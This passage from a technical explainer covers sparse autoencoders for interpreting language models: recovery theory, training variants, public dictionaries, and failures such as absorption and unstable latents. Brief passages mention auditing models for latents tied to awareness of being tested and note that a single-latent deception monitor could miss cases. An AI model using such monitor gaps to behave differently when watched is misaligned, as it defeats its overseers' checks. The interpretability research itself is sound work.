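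The table compares the widths for ten active features out of a million, using natural logarithms and leaving out constants.

| Readout | Inputs it must handle | Order of the width | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation | Every combination | k ln(n/k) is enough | 115 |
| One linear map | Every combination | k² ln n is enough | 1,400 |
| One linear map | Every combination | (k²/ln k) ln(n/k) is necessary | 500 |
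| One linear map | A typical combination | k ln n is enough | 140 |

These numbers show how the requirements grow and are not actual widths. With its constants included, Garg and colleagues' construction needs about 22,000 dimensions to keep every error below 0.5, which is just accurate enough to tell a feature with a value of 1 from an absent one. Their lower bound applies to feature values between −1 and 1 and, in this example, to error tolerances above about 0.07. A similar bound holds when features are only on or off and the readout adds a bias and a ReLU, so it also applies to the encoder of an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

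The last row comes from Vompa, whose bound allows the readout to fail occasionally. With random directions and no noise, a width of

(2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

keeps all n errors below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 1,500 dimensions, compared with 22,000 for the guarantee that covers every combination. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap for on/off features and a ReLU readout. It can identify the active features on almost all inputs with up to about m/log n of them active, but for random directions a guarantee for every input reaches only about √(m/log n).

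For typical inputs, then, the width needed for a linear readout grows in nearly the same way as the width needed for sparse optimisation. The linear readout still leaves some error, and halving that error takes four times the width, whereas basis pursuit is exact when there is no noise. Vompa's result also assumes that the directions are unrelated to which features occur together, but in the network trained on word occurrences, related words such as "December" and "Christmas" had related directions.

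### What the next layer can read

Interpreting a network might not require sparse optimisation. If the network can use only the feature values that its next layer can compute with one weighted sum each, a more powerful decoder would only recover extra values that the network does not use.

The argument has some force, but a network can use more than one layer to read a feature. A decoder can work in rounds. In each round it reads all the features, keeps the strongest and subtracts that feature's contribution, and the next round reads what is left. For the vector (0.707, 0.707), the strongest reading is 1 for C, and subtracting C leaves nothing, so the false readings for A and B disappear. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that a single weighted sum and nonlinearity per feature can't recover every sparse combination perfectly when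 features outnumber dimensions, though several rounds can come close. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can decode in this way, and concludes that language models could pack features too densely for a one-step readout. The proof doesn't address whether trained models do so.

The next layer's task is also easier than the interpreter's. The layer computes only as many weighted sums as it has neurons, and these need to be accurate only on the kinds of input that occur in training. An interpreter looking for unknown problems wants to recover all n features, including on unusual inputs.

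Knowing a feature's direction also isn't enough to determine which weights the next layer uses to read it. In the earliest example, "French" added (2, 1) to the activation vector, but the weights that recovered it were 1 and −1. Garg and colleagues construct a more extreme case by adding one large vector to every feature's direction and a different large vector to every feature's weights. Each direction is then almost perpendicular to the weights that read it, while the directions of different features nearly coincide. This no longer happens if the directions and weights must all have a length close to 1.

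The interpreter still has to check that a recovered value affects the network's behaviour, because a value can be readable but unused, as some ANDs are. The need for this check doesn't justify using only one weighted sum per feature.

A better method of reading features from a layer's activations helps only if the feature directions are right. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests these two problems separately on artificial data. Sparse optimisation recovered the features almost perfectly when the layer was wide enough, while sparse autoencoders levelled off at scores of 0.2 to 0.5, where 1 would be perfect. Replacing their encoders with sparse optimisation while keeping their learned directions didn't close the gap, so most of the problem was with the directions.

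### Finding the directions

Compressed sensing assumes the directions are known, which *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls unrealistic for a neural network. Dictionary learning tries to find them from a large collection of activation vectors. A classical procedure starts with a guess at the directions and estimates sparse feature values for every vector. It then holds those values fixed, adjusts the directions to reduce the reconstruction error, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

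Plotting the two neurons' activations for many inputs in the A-B-C example shows why this might work. If features are rare, most inputs that activate the layer contain only one of them, so most points lie along three rays from the origin, which are the feature directions. If A and B always occurred together at equal strength, all their points would lie on the diagonal, where C is, and nobody could tell from the plot that A and B existed.

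Good reconstruction alone doesn't lead to these rays. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild every point in the plane exactly, without C. A dictionary can even rebuild everything without containing a single true feature. Suppose a layer has two features, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a dictionary has four latents, along (0.707, 0.707), (0.707, −0.707) and their opposites. Each latent's value is the ReLU of the reading along its own direction. The first feature then activates two latents at 0.707 each, and their sum is

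0.707 × (0.707, 0.707) + 0.707 × (0.707, −0.707) = (1, 0).

The second feature works the same way, as does any mixture of the two, so the reconstruction error is always zero.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this problem is general. They study dictionaries without biases, trained only to minimise reconstruction error on activations that are exact sums of feature directions. They use an approximation that is accurate when at most one feature is active on average. If the dictionary has more latents than there are features, many solutions have zero error, and some of them recover none of the features.

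The loss in this theorem has no penalty on the latents' values, so in the four-latent example it is no lower for the true directions than for the rotated ones. Adding a penalty on the sum of the values would make it lower for the true directions, since each feature's values sum to 1.414 with the rotated latents and 1 with its own latent. The theorem therefore doesn't show how well reconstruction and sparsity work together.

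Training can also stop before it reaches a good solution. In another of Tang and colleagues' examples, one latent fires for either feature and outputs (½, ½) each time, while a second latent never fires. The reconstruction is poor, but no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone improves it.

Tang and colleagues tested several methods on artificial activations with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, each active about 1% of the time. By a strict standard of similarity, a sparse autoencoder that keeps only its largest latents found 84.9% of the feature directions, while one with an ordinary ReLU found none. When the researchers tied some latents to known directions, the score of the autoencoder that keeps only its largest latents rose to 87.6% on the remaining features. Good recovery is evidently possible in practice even though the solution isn't unique in theory, at least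 when features outnumber dimensions by so little.

### Right directions, wrong values

A dictionary may contain the right directions and still give the wrong values. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) analyses an autoencoder that uses the same weights to encode and decode, again with no biases and no sparsity penalty. If the features form opposite pairs or polygons, the true directions minimise its loss. But in one of the paper's examples, a feature with its own dimension has a value of 0.5, and two features with opposite directions have values of 1.0 and 0.8. The opposite features partly cancel, so the latents have values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature therefore appears weaker than the first, and the third appears absent.

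No decoder could repair this, because the opposite features have already cancelled in the activation vector. In another example, three features at 120 degrees to each other have values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the latents are 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this error comes from the decoder. Choosing the nonnegative values with the smallest sum that reproduce the activation vector gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which at least identifies the two strongest features.

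Cui and colleagues prove that, in the limit where features become so rare that almost no input contains two, the autoencoder recovers both directions and values, and that this solution is unique. The proof also requires that no two directions overlap positively and that the dictionary has exactly as many latents as features. A space with m dimensions can hold at most 2m directions without positive overlaps, so the proof doesn't apply to a layer with, say, ten features per dimension.

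### Conditions for a unique dictionary

A more encouraging result comes from Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. They show that a set of activation vectors can determine the feature directions even when features outnumber dimensions and nobody knows how many there are. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- Each activation vector contains at most a small, fixed number of features, and none has a negative value.
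- When a feature is present, its average strength is not negligible.
- Of the inputs that contain a given feature, the fraction that also contain any particular other feature is well below 1/√n.
- The directions are nearly perpendicular.

Any other dictionary that explains the same activations and meets the same conditions must then contain nearly the same directions. It may order or scale them differently, or split one feature into several latents whose weighted sum gives the original direction. The proof shows that suitable weighted sums of the recorded activation vectors approximately isolate each feature.

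The condition on features that occur together is hard to meet in language. With a million features, 1/√n is one in a thousand, so "December" would violate the condition if "Christmas" were present in even 1% of the cases where "December" is. Independent features would satisfy it easily. In an experiment with 256 features in 48 dimensions, three of them active at a time, the share of features that a sparse autoencoder recovered fell sharply as the co-occurrence fraction approached the threshold of 1/√256, or about 6%.

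Chen and colleagues also prove that training a simplified sparse autoencoder finds this unique answer. For each feature, at least one latent ends up pointing almost exactly along its direction. The theorem further assumes that the directions are random and that all features are about equally common. Its conditions imply a dictionary of at least about n^1.5 latents for n features, or a billion latents for a million features. Far fewer were enough in simulations, because once one latent in an ordinary autoencoder has learned a feature, the others are less likely to learn it too. The simplified version leaves out this interaction.

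None of these theorems applies directly to a language model. Checking how often features occur together, or how far their directions overlap, would require the list of features that researchers are trying to find. Shi and colleagues note that a guarantee carries over only if its assumptions hold, or if someone proves that it remains valid when they are violated.

Besides collecting activations, interpreters can feed any activation vector into the next layer and observe the output. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 result for functions that are sums of terms, each depending on the input along a single direction. An algorithm that can choose the inputs and observe the outputs can recover those directions, even when there are more directions than input dimensions and the outputs are noisy. The result would apply to a layer only if its output, as a function of its input, had this form.

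## Learning a dictionary with sparse autoencoders

Classical dictionary learning solves an optimisation problem for every activation vector, which is slow for billions of vectors. A sparse autoencoder replaces that optimisation with one pass through a small network. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, chose it partly because it could handle that much data. They also wanted a method about as powerful as the model's own MLP layers, so that it would find only features the model can access.

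Researchers had earlier tried to avoid superposition altogether, even training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons still had several meanings. Suppose four features are equally common, never occur together, and each predicts a different next word. If an on/off neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts that feature's word perfectly but otherwise has to guess among three words, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always has to guess between two words, but the average loss is only ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors the neuron with two meanings.

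### The algorithm

Training a sparse autoencoder takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record one layer's activation vector **a** at many tokens.
2. Encode each vector as a longer list with one number per latent, **f** = ReLU(E(**a** − **c**) + **b**).
3. Rebuild the vector from that list, **â** = D**f** + **c**.
4. Adjust E, D, **b** and **c** slightly to reduce the loss L = |**a** − **â**|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …), and repeat with new vectors.

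The matrix D is the dictionary. Each column belongs to one latent and estimates a feature direction. The encoder, made up of E and **b**, estimates the feature values. The vector **c** is an offset that the autoencoder subtracts at the start and adds back at the end.

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, is the sum that basis pursuit minimises, and λ determines how much it counts. Unlike basis pursuit, the autoencoder doesn't have to rebuild the vector exactly, and it must estimate each value using only one weighted sum, a bias and a ReLU.

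Halving every value in **f** and doubling every column of D halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making any latent inactive. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each column at 1, or by multiplying each value in the penalty by the length of its column.

### Values that come out too small

The L1 penalty makes the estimated values too small. Suppose one latent has exactly the right direction, with length 1, and its feature has the value x. If the estimate is f, the loss is (x − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = x − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature value of 1 is estimated as 0.9.

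The L0 penalty avoids this by adding λ to the loss for each active latent, whatever its value. The best choice is then either f = x, with a loss of λ, or f = 0, with a loss of x². With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder should drop features weaker than about 0.45 and recover the others at full strength.

A ReLU encoder also has trouble separating a feature's presence from its strength, because a bias that removes false readings also lowers the true one, as in the pentagon. In the example with A, B and C, activating only C at a strength of 1 gives readings of 0.707, 0.707 and 1. A bias of −0.707 removes the two false readings but reduces C to 0.293. Larger encoder weights could restore C to 1, but they would give wrong values at other strengths.

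Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replaced ReLU with JumpReLU, which leaves a reading unchanged if it is above a threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero. With θ = 0.8, only C remains in this example, at its correct value of 1. If C had a strength of 0.75, it would also be set to zero.

The threshold θ is hard to train because a tiny change in it affects the loss on an input only if a reading lies right at θ. The slope of the loss with respect to θ is therefore zero on almost every input. But the loss averaged over many inputs changes smoothly with θ, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate its slope from the readings in a narrow window around θ. The earlier Gated autoencoder also separates whether a feature is present from how strong it is, by computing them in two branches of the encoder. If the branches share their weights, the Gated autoencoder is equivalent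 to JumpReLU, but it needs an extra loss term for training.

### Controlling how many latents are active

With an L1 penalty, researchers can control sparsity only indirectly, by trying different values of λ. A TopK autoencoder instead keeps the K largest readings for each token and sets the rest to zero. This removes the need for a sparsity penalty, along with the shrinkage it causes. However, every token gets the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or a technical term. BatchTopK selects the largest readings across a batch of inputs, so the number of latents can vary from token to token.

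Some latents stop activating on any input. These dead latents receive no training signal from the reconstruction, because small changes to their weights don't affect it. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset them to match activation vectors that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. TopK autoencoders usually have an extra loss term that trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the others missed. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which describes a set of dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models, reports that almost all the dictionaries had a negligible number of dead latents after training with such a term.

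Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the variants on the language model Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries with about 131,000 latents. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated autoencoders and at least as accurately as TopK. Randomly chosen latents from all three were about equally interpretable when judged by people and by language models. However, JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated autoencoders did. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, later eliminated such latents by adding a penalty for activating too often.

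### General and specific latents

Enlarging a dictionary can make its general latents less reliable. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for French and one for recipes, and we add a third for recipes in French. The autoencoder can now rebuild a French recipe with one active latent instead of two. A sparsity penalty therefore favours leaving the French latent inactive on those recipes, which makes "French" an inaccurate label for that latent. This fault is known as absorption.

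Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the nested Russian dolls, counteract this by requiring the first latents in the dictionary to work without the later ones. Their loss adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries:

L = |**a** − **â**₁|² + |**a** − **â**₂|² + … + sparsity penalty,

where **â**₁ uses only the first group of latents, **â**₂ uses the first two groups, and so on. If the French latent is in the first group and the French-recipe latent is in the second, the French latent must be active on French recipes to keep the first error low. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, credit the method to Bussmann and colleagues and explain that the smaller dictionaries capture general concepts and the larger ones capture specifics.

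### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Two groups published early results on language models in the autumn of 2023. One group's paper was *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The other group, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They recorded 8 billion activation vectors and trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents, concentrating on one with 4,096.

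Replacing the layer's activations with this dictionary's reconstructions raised the loss 21% as much as setting the activations to zero, so the dictionary recovered 79% of the MLP's contribution to lowering the loss. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. On a rubric for interpretability, the median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the annotator couldn't guess what the neuron represented. The model was very small, so the gap may be narrower in larger ones.

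It was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people used. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three dictionaries and counted a latent as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents | Dead | Live latents, roughly |
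|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A latent for something mentioned once in 100 million tokens would usually count as dead by this test, so some of the dead latents may just activate rarely. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Templeton and colleagues say their list of features is incomplete.

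The latents were often more abstract than those from the one-layer model. One for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. Most latents didn't simply copy a neuron. Of those sampled from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

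### Describing and testing a latent

Nobody can read examples for 12 million latents, so researchers use language models to describe them. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude passages that activated a latent and asked it to explain the latent. They then gave it the explanation with new passages and asked it to predict the latent's activation on each token. The latent's score was the rank correlation between the predicted and true activations over 540 tokens. Half of the new passages came from across the latent's range of activations, so that descriptions that fit only the strongest examples would score lower. Latents scored significantly better than neurons.

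McDougall and colleagues use a simpler test, in which a language model sorts passages by whether they activate the latent. A good score in either test shows that the description fits the latent, but not that the model being interpreted uses the latent. Shi and colleagues cite autoencoders with nearly random directions that score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

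Bricken and colleagues tested some latents much more thoroughly, including number 3450 in the 4,096-latent dictionary, which responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens that activate this latent. The share is 98% when the activation is above 5 and 25% when it is barely above zero. The latent also does not activate on some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-" ("the"), which activates another latent instead.

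No single neuron responds to the same thing as this latent. The latent's direction has entries of magnitude at least 0.1 for 27 neurons, and the neuron with the most similar activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Someone who looked only at individual neurons would probably have missed this feature.

Training uses only the layer's activations and ignores their effect on the model's output, so that effect provides a separate check. When the researchers subtracted the latent's contribution from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. Given the numbers from 1 to 10 with the latent held at its highest observed value, the model continued in Arabic script instead of counting. A dictionary for a second model, trained from a different random starting point, contained a latent whose activations correlated at 0.91 with this one's.

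Changing a latent to influence the output is a form of steering. In its simplest form, the researcher adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation vector:

**a**′ = **a** + α**d**,

where a positive α strengthens the latent and a negative one suppresses it. Templeton and colleagues instead "clamped" latents by setting them to a chosen value. With the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum, Claude identified itself as the bridge.

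A latent for programming errors was active on mistakes in Python, C and Scheme code, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers clamped it to three times its maximum activation, the model responded to correct code with an invented error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value, the model ignored a real bug and gave the output that the corrected code would have produced.

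These experiments show that the direction can control the model's behaviour. They are weaker evidence of what the direction does in ordinary use, because the model never produces such extreme values by itself. The subtraction test on Arabic text doesn't have this problem, since the latent's value never leaves its normal range.

### Open dictionaries

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers need dictionaries for open models. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with separate dictionaries for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. The dictionaries have between about 16,000 and a million latents and combine JumpReLU with Matryoshka training. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over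 a trillion parameters in total.

*Qwen-Scope* followed in May 2026 with TopK dictionaries for the residual streams of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, including mixture-of-experts models. A month later, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) described JumpReLU dictionaries for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, and promised to release the weights. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring dictionaries, also lists some for Olmo 3, gpt-oss and Gemma 4. One, from David Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs*, is a Matryoshka dictionary with about 131,000 latents for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

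Researchers still disagree about how to measure a dictionary's quality, as McDougall and colleagues acknowledge. They are now less interested in new kinds of autoencoder than in using existing ones for practical tasks, such as finding out why a model behaves strangely.

### Auditing and debugging models

*Qwen-Scope* gives an example of such a task. A Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. Ranking the latents by activation revealed a strongly active one for Chinese text, and suppressing it removed the Chinese from the answer. The Qwen team also uses latents during training to discourage unwanted language switching and endless repetition. *SAEPO* (2026) uses them in reinforcement learning to estimate how much credit to give each token in an answer.

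Anthropic uses sparse autoencoders to investigate concerning behaviour in its models. According to *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers typically start with a conversation in which the model behaved badly and look for important latents that were active in it, such as ones that may represent distress or an awareness of being tested. They can then monitor other conversations for the same latents, or trace how those latents influenced the output.

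Finding the important latents takes a lot of work. With 128 active latents per token, a 500-token answer produces 64,000 activations to examine, and many latents only track syntax or particular words. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic narrowed the search by comparing contrasting prompts, but still calls the process unwieldy.

Turn-averaged autoencoders, which Anthropic presented in June 2026, reduce the number of activations. Der and colleagues average the activation vectors of all the tokens in a turn, which is one message from the user or the model, and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the averages. Each turn then has about 128 active latents, regardless of its length. Averaging also favours properties of the whole message. In a 500-token turn, a feature with a value of 1 on a single token contributes only 0.002 to the average, while a feature with a value of 0.5 on every token contributes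 0.5.

The researchers trained both kinds of autoencoder on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public collection of chatbot conversations. In one conversation, the user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the assistant answered 95 instead of the correct 88. The per-token autoencoder's most active latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged autoencoder had a strongly active latent for incorrect answers to number puzzles.

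Der and colleagues picked this example because the contrast was clear, but they also ran a broader comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge chose the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. When it was given the latents from one turn and had to pick out that turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% with per-token ones, which often name specific words in the text.

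An auditor looking for something that happens in only a few tokens would still need the per-token latents, because averaging nearly erases it. Der and colleagues therefore also trained a nested autoencoder, in which half of the latents must reconstruct the turn's average activation and all of them must reconstruct each token's activation. Its squared error on individual tokens was 16.7% of the activations' squared size, compared with 16.2% for the per-token autoencoder. On the averages, its error was 11.6%, compared with 9.7% for the turn-averaged autoencoder.

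## Whether the recovered units are the network's own features

A latent can have a clear description, and even control the model's behaviour, without matching any feature of the network. It may be inactive on some inputs that contain the feature it appears to represent, or it may combine several features, and another dictionary trained on the same layer may not contain it. Many of these faults arise because the training loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents but does not measure whether the latents divide up the input as the network does.

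### General latents with gaps

Absorption is easiest to see with a parent feature and a child feature that occurs only when the parent does. Let the parent be "starts with S" and the child be the word "short". Suppose the parent occurs alone on 8% of inputs and with the child on another 2%. Both features have a value of 1 when present, and their directions **p** and **c** are perpendicular unit vectors.

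The natural dictionary has one latent for each feature. In the alternative dictionary, the second latent has the direction **p** + **c**, and the first is inactive whenever the child is present. An encoder can do this by giving the first latent the weights **p** − **c**, which produce 1 when only the parent is present and 0 when both are.

| Input | Share of inputs | Sum of latent values, one latent per feature | Sum with absorption |
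|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 8% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every input exactly, but the one with absorption has the lower sparsity penalty. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prove that the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases from none to complete. Their proof leaves out the length of **p** + **c**, which is about 1.41. If the penalty multiplies each latent's value by the length of its direction, the average is about 0.108 with absorption, still lower than the 0.12 without it.

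The researchers also trained an autoencoder on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. It recovered all four when they were independent, but it learned the absorbed solution when one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent). Some absorption still occurred when the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time. On inputs that contained both, the parent's latent had a value of 0.67 instead of 1.

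First letters are a good test of absorption in language models because a program can label them and a prompt can elicit them. In a dictionary for the fourth layer of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that was active on most tokens starting with S, but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word was active instead. This second latent's direction overlapped only slightly with that of a probe for the letter S, about a fifth as much as the main latent's did. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

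To check whether the model used this contribution, the researchers set the "short" latent to zero, which greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter. Zeroing the latent had no significant effect once they had removed the S component from its direction. The model therefore used the information that "short" starts with S, even though the latent that seemed to represent this information was inactive. A deception monitor based on a single latent could miss some cases for the same reason.

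Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. They count a case only if the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect, so they probably underestimate how common absorption is.

Matryoshka training removes most of this absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, each with 65,536 latents and an average of 40 active at a time. The absorption rate on the first-letter task was 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.05 for Matryoshka. The Matryoshka dictionary explained slightly less variance (70%, down from 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Much of the problem evidently comes from the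 training loss, which researchers can change.

The nested loss can introduce a different error, called feature hedging, in which a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features. If the first group of latents is too small to represent both parent and child, it can reduce its own reconstruction error by mixing them. In the example above, the single direction that best reconstructs the inputs lies about 13 degrees from the parent's direction, towards the child's. The argument that Matryoshka training finds the parent needs an extra assumption to rule out such mixtures, as *HiPACE* (2026) points out.

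### Splitting and merging

In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B's first layer, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for words starting with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lower-case letter. This feature splitting does little harm if an interpreter finds both latents. The researchers detected it by giving a probe one more latent at a time and checking whether its accuracy jumped. Bussmann and colleagues found that information about each first letter was spread over three latents on average with BatchTopK, but was in a single latent with Matryoshka training.

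Splitting is more of a problem when the general feature has no latent of its own. A dictionary might contain separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation, even if later layers respond to punctuation as a whole. The punctuation direction then appears only as part of each specific latent's direction.

Independent features can also merge into a single latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square, whereas a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations, even if the network computes colour and shape separately.

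Combinations of features take up many latents. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents if each colour and shape has its own, but 100 if each combination does, so a small dictionary has too few latents to merge them. A larger dictionary has room for rarer features, but also for more combinations and special cases. Bussmann and colleagues found that other autoencoders often did worse on practical tests as their dictionaries grew, while Matryoshka autoencoders stayed level or improved on almost all of them.

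### Disagreement between dictionary sizes

If dictionaries converged on the network's own features as they grew, a larger dictionary should contain the latents of a smaller one, plus others that the smaller one lacks. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents between dictionaries of different sizes. If adding a latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one reduces the reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller one lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now contains it twice.

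The researchers used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, each with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second smallest, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest dictionary's reconstructions were considerably worse on text that activated this latent. Smaller dictionaries therefore miss features, as one would expect.

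Many of the remaining latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggested they were combinations. To examine this, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents instead of on activation vectors. It rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". A latent for Albert Einstein was made up of meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German things and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

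Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend trying several sizes for each task. They have strong evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but weaker evidence that the Einstein latent is only a combination of other features. The meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so the Einstein latent may also have a component of its own. Networks also tend to give related features overlapping directions, as Prieto and colleagues found with "December" and "Christmas", so a genuine Einstein feature could overlap with a scientist feature.

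### Disagreement between training runs

Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the initial weights. They counted two latents from different runs as a match if their directions had an inner product of at least 0.7. This allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, but in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only 0.04.

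A latent counted as stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and as unstable if it had one in at most 5%. The results depended on the type of autoencoder.

| Autoencoder | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

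Longer training reduced the unstable share for TopK, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable latents matter less than the stable ones. They are active less than half as often, and their descriptions mention fragments of words much more frequently. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to make up for their being active less often, and this still did much less damage to the reconstructions and to the model's predictions than removing the stable ones.

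The individual directions of the unstable latents differ between runs, but as a group the latents occupy a similar part of activation space each time, so they are not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. The autoencoders identified the plane but divided it up differently each time because so many directions were crowded into it. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

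Stability is useful evidence that a latent depends on the data rather than on its random starting point. When the procedure was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well, so their scores would not have been a reliable way to tell that the network had learned nothing.

But a stable latent can still be wrong. Absorption reduces the loss whatever the initial weights are, so every run may learn a latent with the same gap. The ReLU autoencoder was by far the most stable in the table, yet an autoencoder of this kind recovered none of the features, by a strict standard, in Tang and colleagues' test on artificial data. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested training, which reduces absorption, doesn't ensure that the same useful latents reappear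 from run to run.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

With artificial data, researchers can compare latents directly with the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per input. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active latents, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction overlapped with it by more than 0.8.

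When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders also recovered almost none. Explained variance at this level therefore can't by itself show that a dictionary has found the right directions. Templeton and colleagues reported a similar level, at least 65%, for their dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet.

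The ordinary TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features from the same data. The activations therefore contained enough information to find the directions, and the other autoencoders failed to use it. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on how many units can be active for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

In a second test, some features were thousands of times more common than others, which is closer to real data. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. This matters for safety because a mechanism that a model rarely uses might depend on rare features, and an autoencoder that misses those features has barely any more reconstruction error.

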